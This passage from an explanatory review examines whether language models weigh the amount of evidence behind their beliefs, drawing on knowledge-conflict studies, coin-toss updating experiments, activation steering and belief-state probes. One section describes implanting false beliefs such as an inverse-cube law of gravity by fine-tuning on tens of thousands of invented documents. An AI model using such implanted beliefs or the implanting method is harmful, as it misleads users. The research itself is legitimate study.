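Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, made one of the first attempts to relate this kind of resistance to counts from a model's own training data. They placed a short text, the context, before a question and measured how far it changed the model's answers. If p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a to question q after context c, and p(a | q) is that probability averaged over all the contexts, then the persuasion score of a context is

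persuasion(c) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ].

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the context makes no difference. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion over contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q).

H is entropy, the average of −log p, which is zero when one answer is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. H(A | q) is the entropy of the answer probabilities after they are averaged over contexts, and H(A | C, q) is the average of the entropies calculated for each context. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

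If the context is the result of one more toss, susceptibility is about 0.003 nats for coin A and 0.0000005 nats for coin B. Both coins start at a probability of 0.5, so the difference comes entirely from the number of earlier tosses. Susceptibility would therefore be a good measure of weight among beliefs that start with the same probability.

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's capital, from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation they used 50 real names and 50 names that GPT-4 had invented, along with 600 contexts such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz". Some contexts included "definitely" and others included "is not". They tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and estimated the probability of each answer from its first token.

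In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any relation, and the difference generally grew with model size. This makes sense if a model has to learn something about a name before it can resist a false statement about it.

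An invented name is an extreme case because it has no mentions. For real facts, the researchers counted how often each name appeared within 50 words of its answer in the Pile, the public corpus on which the Pythia models trained. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, so frequency accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Rare facts had both high and low susceptibility scores, and the highest scores fell as the count rose.

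Each name appeared in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so the score mostly reflects how much a sentence about something else affects the answer, for example whether a false claim about Peru's capital affects the answer about Slovenia's. A careful reasoner would ignore the claim about Peru however little they knew about Slovenia, so much of the score does not measure resistance to contrary evidence. Sentences that mentioned the right name had more effect than others in at least 95 per cent of relations with open questions, but they make up only 1 per cent of the average.

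### Contradicting a model's own answer

A more direct test is to contradict the particular fact. Jeripity Venkata did this in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), using 450 PopQA questions and five models. He divided the questions into three groups of 150 by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects, which ranged from fewer than 400 in the least popular group to almost half a million in the most popular. For each question, he stated a false answer of the right type as fact, for instance that John Farrow directed *Breaking Bad*.

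In one version, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation included the model's earlier answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

| | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After own answer, least popular | After own answer, most popular |
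|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the sentence appeared alone, popularity made little or no difference in four of the five models. When a model's own answer was already in the conversation, popular facts were harder to overturn in all five, though only barely in Gemini. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because about a quarter of its replies in that version gave neither answer.

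These results are hard to read as a direct measure of evidential weight. A model's own earlier answer is not new evidence about who directed a film, yet Claude adopted the false answer about popular subjects 99 per cent of the time when it saw the sentence alone and 72 per cent when its earlier answer was included. The sentence alone may have been so effective that it hid real differences between facts, which the earlier answer then brought out. But the version with the earlier answer also told the model that the new source disagreed. When Jeripity Venkata reminded the models of their answers within a single message, without that warning, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer about 99 per cent of the time for both the least and the most popular subjects.

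Instructions mattered even more. On 100 of the questions, all five models almost always gave the false answer when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6 per cent (GPT-5.5) to 71 per cent (DeepSeek). A model that repeats a false answer may therefore be reporting what the document says without any change in its credence.

Part of the resistance may also come from a general tendency to follow training over the prompt, whatever the fact. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in the hidden states that shifts a model between following the prompt and following what it learned in training. A direction they obtained from simple factual conflicts also worked on tasks involving retrieved documents, memory and rules. Such a tendency could explain why one model's answers are harder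 to overturn than another's, but not why popular facts are harder to overturn than obscure ones. The source of the contradiction may matter too. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines how a claim's stated authority affects whether a model follows it. A reasoner should respond to authority, since a better source provides stronger evidence, but the effect of authority is separate from that of the evidence the model already had.

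Something other than the number of mentions could explain the difference between popular and obscure facts. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of the answers that were later challenged were probably guesses, especially about obscure subjects. When Llama received the single-message reminder, it gave up 83 per cent of its wrong answers but only 57 per cent of its right ones. The other four models showed no significant difference between right and wrong answers.

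Some of the false answers were also absurd. Farrow died decades before *Breaking Bad* first aired, and another sentence named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model could reject these using other information it learned about Farrow or the king, regardless of how often the true answer appeared in its training data. When Jeripity Venkata excluded all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, the association between popularity and resistance after Llama's own answer fell by about half but remained significant.

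Page views are also a poor substitute for training counts, especially for obscure subjects.

### Facts that change

A fact's popularity is not always the best predictor of how hard it is to overturn. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that stay the same with facts that change over time or that people dispute. It used 2,500 facts that nobody had edited on Wikidata and 2,495 that editors had changed more than once. It also used the histories of controversial Wikipedia articles to find 694 questions on which editors had repeatedly reversed each other's answers.

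For the unchanging and changeable facts, the researchers took a Wikipedia passage and replaced the answer with a similar one. They then sampled several answers, with and without the passage, from three models of about 7 billion parameters. Their coherent persuasion score groups answers by meaning and averages the divergence between the probabilities in the two conditions. A high score means the passage changed the model's output a lot.

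The researchers found that passages influenced the models most on facts that never or seldom change. One might expect the reverse, because a passage about a new office holder is more believable than one that changes a composer's birthplace. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of the results, persuasion had a correlation of −0.27 with how often a fact had changed and −0.10 with popularity. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a lecture by one of the researchers, describes a fact's changeability as the most consistent sign across models that a passage would have little effect.

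This result fits an explanation in terms of weight better than the others do. When the training text gives several rival answers, each answer has a lower probability, but every mention adds to the total evidence. In the beta model, a belief supported by 500 of 1,000 sources starts at a lower probability than one supported by 9 of 10, yet it changes far less after ten contrary reports. If only starting probability mattered, the belief with divided support would be easier to shift.

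The study does not show that this happens inside the models, because the number of edits to a fact does not measure how often the training text mentions it. A passage about a changeable fact may also be weaker evidence against the model's answer. If the passage names a different champion, both names could be right for different years, whereas a composer cannot have two birthplaces.

Jeripity Venkata's own data showed the opposite pattern. Page views strongly predicted whether a model would keep its answer, and Wikidata edits added nothing to the prediction. The two measures had almost zero correlation with each other. However, he counted edits to everything about a subject, while Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. Editors may change a film's entry a hundred times without changing the director's name. His questions were also mostly about stable facts, such as who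 wrote a book, so they don't show what happens when facts change.

### Familiar names in altered documents

If facts seen often in training were harder to overturn, models might make more errors on altered versions of familiar documents when the names in those documents were common in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) had the data to check this in *MemoReason*, although they were studying reasoning rather than resistance to changed facts. They took 100 passages about well-known subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every passage with invented names, dates and numbers. All nine models they tested were less accurate on the invented versions when the questions required reasoning and the right answer had changed.

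The researchers used Infini-gram to count how often the original names occurred in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data. They expected the model to lose more accuracy on passages with more frequent names. The correlation was −0.10, slightly in the opposite direction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This is weak evidence against an effect of frequency, because the passages were all about famous subjects and the count was an average over every name in a passage, so a rare fact about a famous person would have looked common.

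Another part of the study comes closer to testing resistance. The researchers kept the real names but changed the numbers and dates, so that the passages contradicted what the models had probably learned. They then checked how often a wrong answer was the real-world one. The rate, averaged over reasoning questions, was only 2 to 3 per cent in the four models tested. Questions that a model never got wrong count as zero in this average, so the rate among actual errors is higher. The prompt also told the models to use only the document, an instruction that had removed nearly all resistance in Jeripity Venkata's tests as well.

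### Beliefs implanted by training

A sentence in the prompt may contradict something a model has read thousands of times. Researchers can control this exposure by creating the belief themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, with 40,000 invented documents for each. The 24 claims ranged from believable ones, such as an invented decision by a professional golfer, to plainly false ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

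The researchers then tried to talk the model out of each claim. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue with it over four turns. The model continued to assert most of the claims and often defended them with details from its training documents. It mainly gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Asking another model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

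When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead, the model used it in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it under the same pressure. The two methods can therefore produce similar answers until someone objects. This suggests that extensive training can make a belief more resilient than a single statement in the prompt can. But the methods differ in the kind of exposure as well as the amount, because the model can see a prompt and disregard it but cannot inspect the documents it trained on.

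Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false claims usually took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on direct questions, while belief in the least plausible claims kept rising with more documents. For the plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on 40,000 different ones for the same total amount of training. For one of the least plausible claims, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief on open questions from 80 to 50 per cent.

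More training documents make a model more likely to assert a claim, but this experiment does not show that they make the claim harder to overturn once the model asserts it. The number of documents changed how strongly the model believed the claim before the debate. A better test would compare how claims fare in the debate when the model believes them equally strongly after 10,000 and 40,000 documents.

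Belief in the claims stayed about the same regardless of the sources' apparent credibility, when the researchers revised the documents to cite famous institutions, fictional ones or none. All the documents for a claim also came from a single invented description, so the model's belief is resilient without any evidence behind it, like the prior Beta(501, 501) described earlier.

### Could probability alone explain the resistance?

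Suppose each sentence that contradicts a belief subtracts 3 from the belief's natural log-odds. A reasoner would subtract the same amount after a report that is about 20 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The subtraction is the same no matter how many observations support the belief.

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
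| 0.5 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 0.98 |

If only two answers are possible and the model gives the more probable one, the same contrary evidence can change its answer when that answer's initial probability is 0.9 but not when it is 0.999. Models are usually more accurate, and often more confident, about popular facts. This higher confidence could produce the pattern Jeripity Venkata found even if the models had no record of how much evidence they had seen.

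Measuring changes in log-odds would not solve this problem for facts that nobody disputes. Under Laplace's rule, k assertions and no denials give a claim odds of k + 1 to 1. One denial makes the odds k + 1 to 2, half what they were. In general, n denials divide the odds by n + 1, which subtracts log(n + 1) from the log-odds whatever the value of k. A reasoner who kept an exact count of the evidence would therefore behave like one who subtracted a fixed amount from the log-odds of every belief.

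The two reasoners differ only when the evidence is divided. Ten tails move the log-odds of heads from 0 to −0.98 for coin A, but only to −0.02 for coin B. Most facts in PopQA, such as who directed a film, are more like an unbroken run of heads, so the four-cell design described earlier uses sources that disagree.

The susceptibility score has a related problem, because it cannot exceed the entropy of the answers, H(A | q). For a yes-or-no question, that limit is 0.325 nats if the averaged probability of one answer is 0.9, and about 40 times lower, 0.008 nats, if it is 0.999. The limit depends on the model's answers averaged over all the contexts, so it can be high even for a model that was certain before it read any of them. But if common facts simply have more certain answers, their highest scores should be lower, which is the pattern Du and colleagues found.

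Some evidence suggests that starting probability has a large effect. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each false claim when choosing between it and the true version. On most of their tests, the logarithm of this probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well training implanted the claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well. A very low probability for the false version means a very high one for the true version, so these results show that confident beliefs are harder to replace. The remaining 40 per cent of the variation could include an effect of evidential weight, but it could equally reflect measurement error or differences between the documents.

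However, one finding suggests that uncertain beliefs are no easier to change than confident ones. Marjanović and colleagues also measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers have many different meanings, and Jeripity Venkata gives its correlation with persuasion as 0.003.

The persuasion score may have hidden such an effect, because overturning a confident belief changes the probabilities more than overturning a doubtful one. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a passage lowers the probability of the old one to 0.01. The divergence formula that Marjanović and colleagues used gives a change of 4.6 nats if the old answer started at 0.999, and 2.6 nats if it started at 0.7. Confident beliefs might therefore be overturned less often but produce higher scores when they are, and the two effects could cancel out.

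None of these studies held a model's starting probability for a fact fixed while varying how often the fact appeared in training. Du and colleagues let the probability vary with the facts they sampled. Jeripity Venkata did not control for whether the model's first answer was right, a limitation he acknowledges. Marjanović and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other predictors but did not match facts on probability, and Tighidet and colleagues compared accuracy across documents. Slocum and colleagues used starting probability to predict which claims a model would adopt, but did not compare claims with equal starting probabilities and different training frequencies. Coin-toss experiments can fix both the probability and the number of observations exactly, but they test how a model uses evidence in the prompt, not evidence from training.

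## Do models keep track of how much evidence they have been shown?

If a model keeps track of the evidence in a prompt, new evidence should change its answer about a coin less after 64 tosses than after 8 with the same share of heads. In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested this on nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, none consistently gave 64 tosses the right weight. Three of the models also answered after reasoning in writing, and they came close to the right weight when they did.

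The researchers told the model in each prompt that a coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads. Some prompts then gave a record of the tosses in order, as a string of H and T. Others gave a summary, such as 27 heads in 64 tosses. The two contain the same evidence, because order is irrelevant when the chance of heads is fixed. A new line then gave sixteen more tosses, of which 25 or 75 per cent were heads. Before and after these tosses, the researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next one. A consistent reasoner would give the same figure for both questions, with the probability expressed as a percentage.

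### Working out the weight

The method compares how much the old tosses affect the final answer with how much the new ones do. The table shows what Laplace's rule gives for two records of 64 tosses after 16 new tosses.

| | 4 heads in the 16 new tosses | 12 heads in the 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in the first 64 | 0.256 | 0.354 |
| 48 heads in the first 64 | 0.646 | 0.744 |

Moving down a column raises the share of heads in the old record by 0.5 and the answer by 0.39. The slope for the old evidence, a, is therefore 0.39/0.5, or 0.78. Moving across a row raises the share of heads in the new tosses by 0.5 and the answer by 0.098, so the slope for the new evidence, S, is about 0.195. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

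w = m × a/S = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64.

This equals the length of the record, as it should. A model with slopes of 0.5 and 0.4 would have a weight of only 20, because the 16 new tosses would affect its answer almost as much as the 64 old ones. Using a ratio also corrects for excess caution. If a model reported every probability as halfway between the correct figure and 0.5, both slopes would halve and w would stay the same.

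### What 64 tosses were worth

The table gives the weight of 64 tosses for each model and each question. The correct value is 64 throughout.

| | Expected count, record | Expected count, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
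| Gemma-3-27B | not readable | not readable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave records the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and summaries the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models did no better. The weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models, compared with 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters. When asked about the next toss, the largest models treated a record and its summary alike, but they gave both about half the correct weight or less.

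The researchers also compared records and summaries more directly, without using slopes. They took records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates for the next toss within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six smaller models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B responded about equally to both.

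The number of tosses given in a summary had little effect on the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When it rose from 8 to 64, the weight for the next-toss question changed by a factor of only 0.8 to 1.7, when it should have grown by a factor of 8. The effect on Qwen3.8-27B was too large, at least when it was asked for the expected count. Its weight rose from 14 to 205, a factor of about 15.

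Some of these figures are averages over very different answers. When Qwen3-235B estimated the expected count after a summary and sixteen new tosses, 74 per cent of its answers repeated the proportion in the summary. Most of the others used the new tosses. Its weight of 100 therefore does not mean that the model consistently treated the summary as 100 tosses.

Layout also affected how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next letter in the sequence responded to sixteen new tosses. The slope was 0.36 when the new tosses had their own line and zero when they continued the line of the original 64. The correct slope is 0.195 in both cases.

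The low weights for records could partly reflect a preference for recent tosses. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached the more favourable conclusion that models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most deviations come from poor starting beliefs. But their fitted updating rule also discounts earlier tosses slightly with each new toss. If each toss counts for 95 per cent as much as the one after it, even an endless record carries only as much weight as 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, tosses. A model like this would keep track of recent evidence but not of the total. That is a mistake when the prompt says the coin's chance is fixed, though it would be sensible for a coin that might change. Discounting earlier tosses cannot explain why summaries receive the wrong weight, since a summary has no order.

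Even the estimates can be poor over a long series. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 tosses, one per conversation turn. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' estimates frequently moved too close to 0 or 1.

### Writing out the counts

Three of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, did much better when they reasoned in writing before answering. In their answers, 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67, whether the prompt gave a record of the tosses or a summary. When the models answered the same next-toss question directly, the weights ranged from 16 to 107.

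In their written reasoning, the models usually stated the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They were weakest at counting long records. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount should have changed Qwen3.8-27B's answer, the answer matched the wrong count. The models were therefore computing from the numbers they had written, not from a separate internal record of the evidence.

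Leading commercial models also did better than the open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight of 66 whether they were shown as records or summaries, but its reasoning cannot be switched off. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave records a weight of 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave both a weight of 58 to 64, although it still used some reasoning on 5 per cent of prompts. Gemini's result is the best evidence that a model can weigh 64 tosses correctly without writing anything out. But outsiders can see only its replies, so they cannot tell whether it keeps a count internally or computes one when needed.

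### Beliefs added by steering

Li and colleagues also changed the model's beliefs without changing the text. They used steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states. Their vector was the average difference between the hidden states for records with 75 per cent heads and those for records with 25 per cent heads. They added it at the end of another record to make the model expect more heads, or subtracted it to make the model expect fewer.

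In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, steering changed the prediction by about as much as a real difference between records did, and in one case by 50 per cent more. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 per cent of that change remained in Llama and at most 24 per cent in Qwen, whereas both retained more than 40 per cent of the effect of a difference between real records of sixteen tosses. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the change, so the reduction came from the new tosses and not just from the extra text.

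Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, kept 34 to 61 per cent of the added belief after sixteen tosses, compared with 29 per cent of the difference between real records. The other three models that the researchers could steer did not predict tosses well enough for the test to work.

The researchers then tried to increase a record's weight directly. They took the average difference between hidden states after records of 64 tosses and after records of 8, and added it to the hidden states for a record of 8. If weight had its own direction in the hidden states, this should have made the short record harder to overrule. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record's weight stayed between 3 and 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it stayed between 2 and 3, compared with 21. Copying hidden states from the end of a long record into a short one did not work either.

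The third of the four tests set out earlier is whether changing a signal changes the model's behaviour. No signal for weight has passed this test, even in the simplest setting. The models might still represent weight in a form that neither method could change, such as one spread over the hidden states of the whole record.

### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models have an answer but keep no count of the evidence behind it. Attention lets a language model draw on hidden states from every earlier position in the prompt, so each time it answers, it can use the text to re-estimate the proportion of coin flips that landed heads. How resistant its answer is to change depends on how much the old text still affects the new estimate.

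This account explains several of the results. A steered belief isn't based on any tosses, so the model has no earlier tosses to weigh against new ones. A summary states the number of tosses, but a model answering directly may pick up only the proportion. The two questions lead to different weights because they make the model use the text in different ways. Written reasoning helps because it puts the total into the text, where the model can use it.

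One experiment tested the account more directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from every position after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, so their hidden states could have kept a running count. But the weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2 tosses, and the record's effect on the initial prediction fell by about the same proportion, to 34 per cent of its original size. The model evidently needed access to the early tosses themselves. Because both measures fell together, however, the experiment cannot rule out a separate store of weight elsewhere.

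The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, replaces ordinary attention in three of every four layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it reads. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that a model with full attention can rederive a belief from the text, whereas a recurrent model has to carry it forward. A belief added to the recurrent state might well last longer. But Qwen3.8-27B is also newer than the two models that lost the steered belief, and it is the only recurrent model in the comparison, so its design may not be the reason it kept the belief. The recurrent state also did not give it accurate weights.

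### Evidence and steering as changes in log-odds

Other research appears to show that steering and evidence do the same kind of thing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. The prompt first gave up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the chosen personality, and the researchers also steered the model towards or away from it. One equation predicted the results:

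log-odds of a fitting answer = b + c × s + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's starting tendency, s is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples. The researchers fitted b, c, γ and α to the model's behaviour, and the predictions correlated at 0.98 with results left out of the fitting. Steering adds a constant, like a change in the prior, while examples add evidence with diminishing returns.

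Suppose that b is −4, γ is 0.5 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 64 examples to reach even odds, because 0.5 × √64 is 4. Steering that adds 4 to the log-odds achieves this with no examples. Another 16 examples would then raise the log-odds by 2 for the steered model, but by only 0.47 for the model that has already seen 64. So even in this equation, the same evidence can change two equally probable beliefs by different amounts, and it changes the one that came from steering more.

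The diminishing returns are not a sign that the model tracks weight correctly, because an ideal reasoner would not show them here. If the speaker either has the personality or does not, and each example is equally informative, every example should add the same amount to the log-odds. This amount is Good's weight of evidence, and the current log-odds are all the reasoner needs for later updating. The amount of past evidence matters when the unknown quantity can take many values, as a coin's chance of heads can.

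The two studies also steered differently. Bigelow and colleagues kept the vector in place while the model read the examples, whereas Li and colleagues added theirs only once in the experiment where new tosses removed the steered belief. When Li and colleagues kept their vector in place at every position, it too shifted the log-odds in a way that new evidence did not remove, so the findings are compatible. The difference between adding a vector once and keeping it in place also matters for facts learned in training.

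### Belief states inside the model

A model's hidden states can contain a whole probability distribution, which is a harder result to reconcile. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small models on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves between states that an observer cannot see, and produces symbols as it goes. The observer's belief state is the probability, for each state, that the process is in it now.

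One of their examples is a sequence that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1. If the first two digits you see are 01, the next must be the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If you see 10 instead, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but because you don't know where you are in the cycle. These two beliefs about your position give the same prediction for the next digit but lead to different predictions for later ones, much like the beliefs about coins A and B.

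The researchers trained a model on a more complicated process in which many belief states share the same next prediction. The model still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states, with an R² (the share of variation in one quantity that another explains) of 0.95. Differences in the next prediction explained much less, with an R² of 0.31.

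In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in six ordinary open models that had never trained on these processes. They showed each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 processes. Probes could read the correct belief state from the hidden states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the hidden states held more information about the belief state than the correct next-letter probabilities do. Replacing the belief state with another one moved the next-letter prediction towards the probabilities that match the new state. But the researchers could not establish whether the extra information affects predictions further ahead, as evidential weight would have to.

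These results are compatible with the coin experiments because they concern a different kind of uncertainty. Shai and colleagues distinguish learning how a process works from working out which state it is in. The probes in ordinary models used only positions after the first 15,000 letters, when predictions had stopped improving and the model had presumably learned the process. They therefore measured which state the process was in, not how much evidence the model had about its rules. With a coin whose chance of heads is fixed but unknown, the only thing to learn is the rule.

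The theory behind this work can treat the coin's unknown chance as a hidden state that never changes. The ideal belief state is then the full beta distribution, including its pseudo-count, and an ideal predictor would have to keep that information or be able to recover it. The coin experiments, however, suggest that most of the open models do this badly, so the finding about position in a cycle may not extend to a count of evidence.

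Hidden states can also represent a distribution without representing the weight of evidence behind it. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a long series of random numbers and found that its hidden states reflected both their mean and their spread. The spread differs from uncertainty about the mean because it stays at about 100 however many numbers one sees, while uncertainty about the mean shrinks.

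The same study tested resilience directly. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the series switched to a mean of 700. A reasoner who assumed that nothing had changed would average all the numbers and expect only 336 after 100 new ones. The model moved to the new mean much faster. This was the better response because the series had changed, but it means that 1,000 observations had not made the old belief firm.

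A probe can also find information that no longer has much effect on a model's decisions. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, small models learned to predict sequences and then trained on a task that required only some of what they had learned. Probes could still recover most of the unneeded information, but the models' decisions responded to it only 15 per cent as strongly as before.

### Evidence that is no longer in the text

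The evidence for a fact learned in pretraining is not in the model's context, so any record of that evidence must be in its parameters.

A model can combine evidence from its training data that it fails to combine in a prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short pieces of code, each with the result of one toss of a named coin. The model could then report something about the coin's bias, although no training example had stated it. When the researchers instead put up to 200 relevant examples in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, the model essentially failed. GPT-3.5 is an old model and they did not try to improve the prompts, but a model that uses evidence poorly in a prompt does not necessarily use it poorly in training.

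The experiment measured whether the model had learned the coin's bias, but not how easily new evidence would change its estimate. Training on 700 heads in 1,000 tosses might have the same effect as training on 70 in 100, or a stronger one. Nobody varied the number of training tosses and then gave the model new tosses.

In one version of the coin prompts, Li and colleagues gave models the sixteen new tosses with no earlier record or summary, so only the model's prior from training could pull against them. Llama-3.1-8B's prior carried as much weight as 887 tosses in its stated estimates, but only 14 in its predictions of the next letter. If the model stored a single pseudo-count, the two figures would match. The larger figure also doesn't reflect 887 tosses' worth of evidence, because the model had no earlier data on this coin.

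A learned fact might work like the vector that stayed in place. Like that vector, the parameters act at every position, so training could add a constant to an answer's log-odds, and contrary sentences would not remove it. This would help explain why learned facts can resist contradiction even though a single push in the hidden states does not. But if training added only this constant, the same contrary evidence would have the same effect on two equally probable facts, even if the training data mentioned one ten times and the other ten thousand times.

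Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that could begin to settle this. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model until they made the same prediction, training one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. For a coin, the first copy might train on individual tosses, 70 per cent of them heads, and the second on statements that the chance of heads is 0.7. Researchers would then give both copies the same contrary tosses in a prompt and test whether they revised their predictions at the same rate and along the same curve. Nobody has yet reported results from such a comparison.

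A difference between the two copies would show that the form of training affects how readily a model revises a prediction, but not that the model keeps track of how much evidence it has been shown. The second copy might treat 0.7 as a fixed rule, as the models in the coin study did when they did not revise a probability that they were instructed to assume. A test for tracking would need the same control as the four-cell design, with one copy trained on 1,000 different tosses and another on ten tosses repeated a hundred times. Both copies would have to make the same prediction before they read the contrary tosses.

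## Is training frequency a reason for the model's belief or only its cause?

A cause of a belief explains why someone holds it, while a reason counts in favour of its being true. Often one thing is both. When someone looks out of the window and sees rain, what they see causes them to believe that it is raining and is also good evidence that it is. But a hypnotist could plant the same belief in someone in a windowless room. That belief would have a cause, and might even be true, but the person would have no reason for it.

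Mentions of a fact in the training data clearly cause a model's answers, since deleting the relevant documents made correct answers much rarer. If they are only causes, more mentions strengthen the model's disposition to give an answer without adding evidence for it, just as a hypnotist adds no evidence for a suggestion by repeating it.

### Why frequency might be only a cause

A person who doubts something they have read can often go back to the source. A model that answers from training has no record of the texts it was trained on, so it cannot check whether two articles relied on the same press release. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) discusses other AI programs that store the reasons for each belief and can drop a belief when its reasons fail.

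Things that have no bearing on truth also affect training. A developer who shows a model its encyclopedia text four times instead of once strengthens the model's belief in every claim in that text, but adds no evidence for any of them. Copies on the web have much the same effect. The 40,000 invented documents that Slocum and colleagues used for each false claim were close to a hypnotist's suggestion, which can cause a belief without giving a reason for it.

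These points show that frequency alone is not enough to give a model a reason for a belief, but mentions of a claim could still sometimes provide one. People are also misled by copied reports, and we still count reports as evidence.

The argument that frequency is a reason for the model's belief starts from the fact that people repeat true claims more than false ones, at least on many subjects. Suppose that 40 per cent of true claims of some kind appear at least 100 times in a corpus, but only 4 per cent of false ones do. Learning that a claim appears at least 100 times then multiplies its odds of being true by 10, so the count is good evidence for anyone who knows it. A model doesn't have the count in that form, but its training has turned the mentions into a probability, so it may be like someone who formed a belief from good evidence and then forgot the evidence.

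### Forgotten evidence

Most people know who wrote *Hamlet* but could not say how they learned it. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman used this kind of forgetting to argue against the foundations theory, which requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon beliefs that lack an adequate one. He argued that people can't remember most of their justifications and shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds. The theory would therefore require them to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman's alternative, a coherence theory, lets a person keep a belief unless they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

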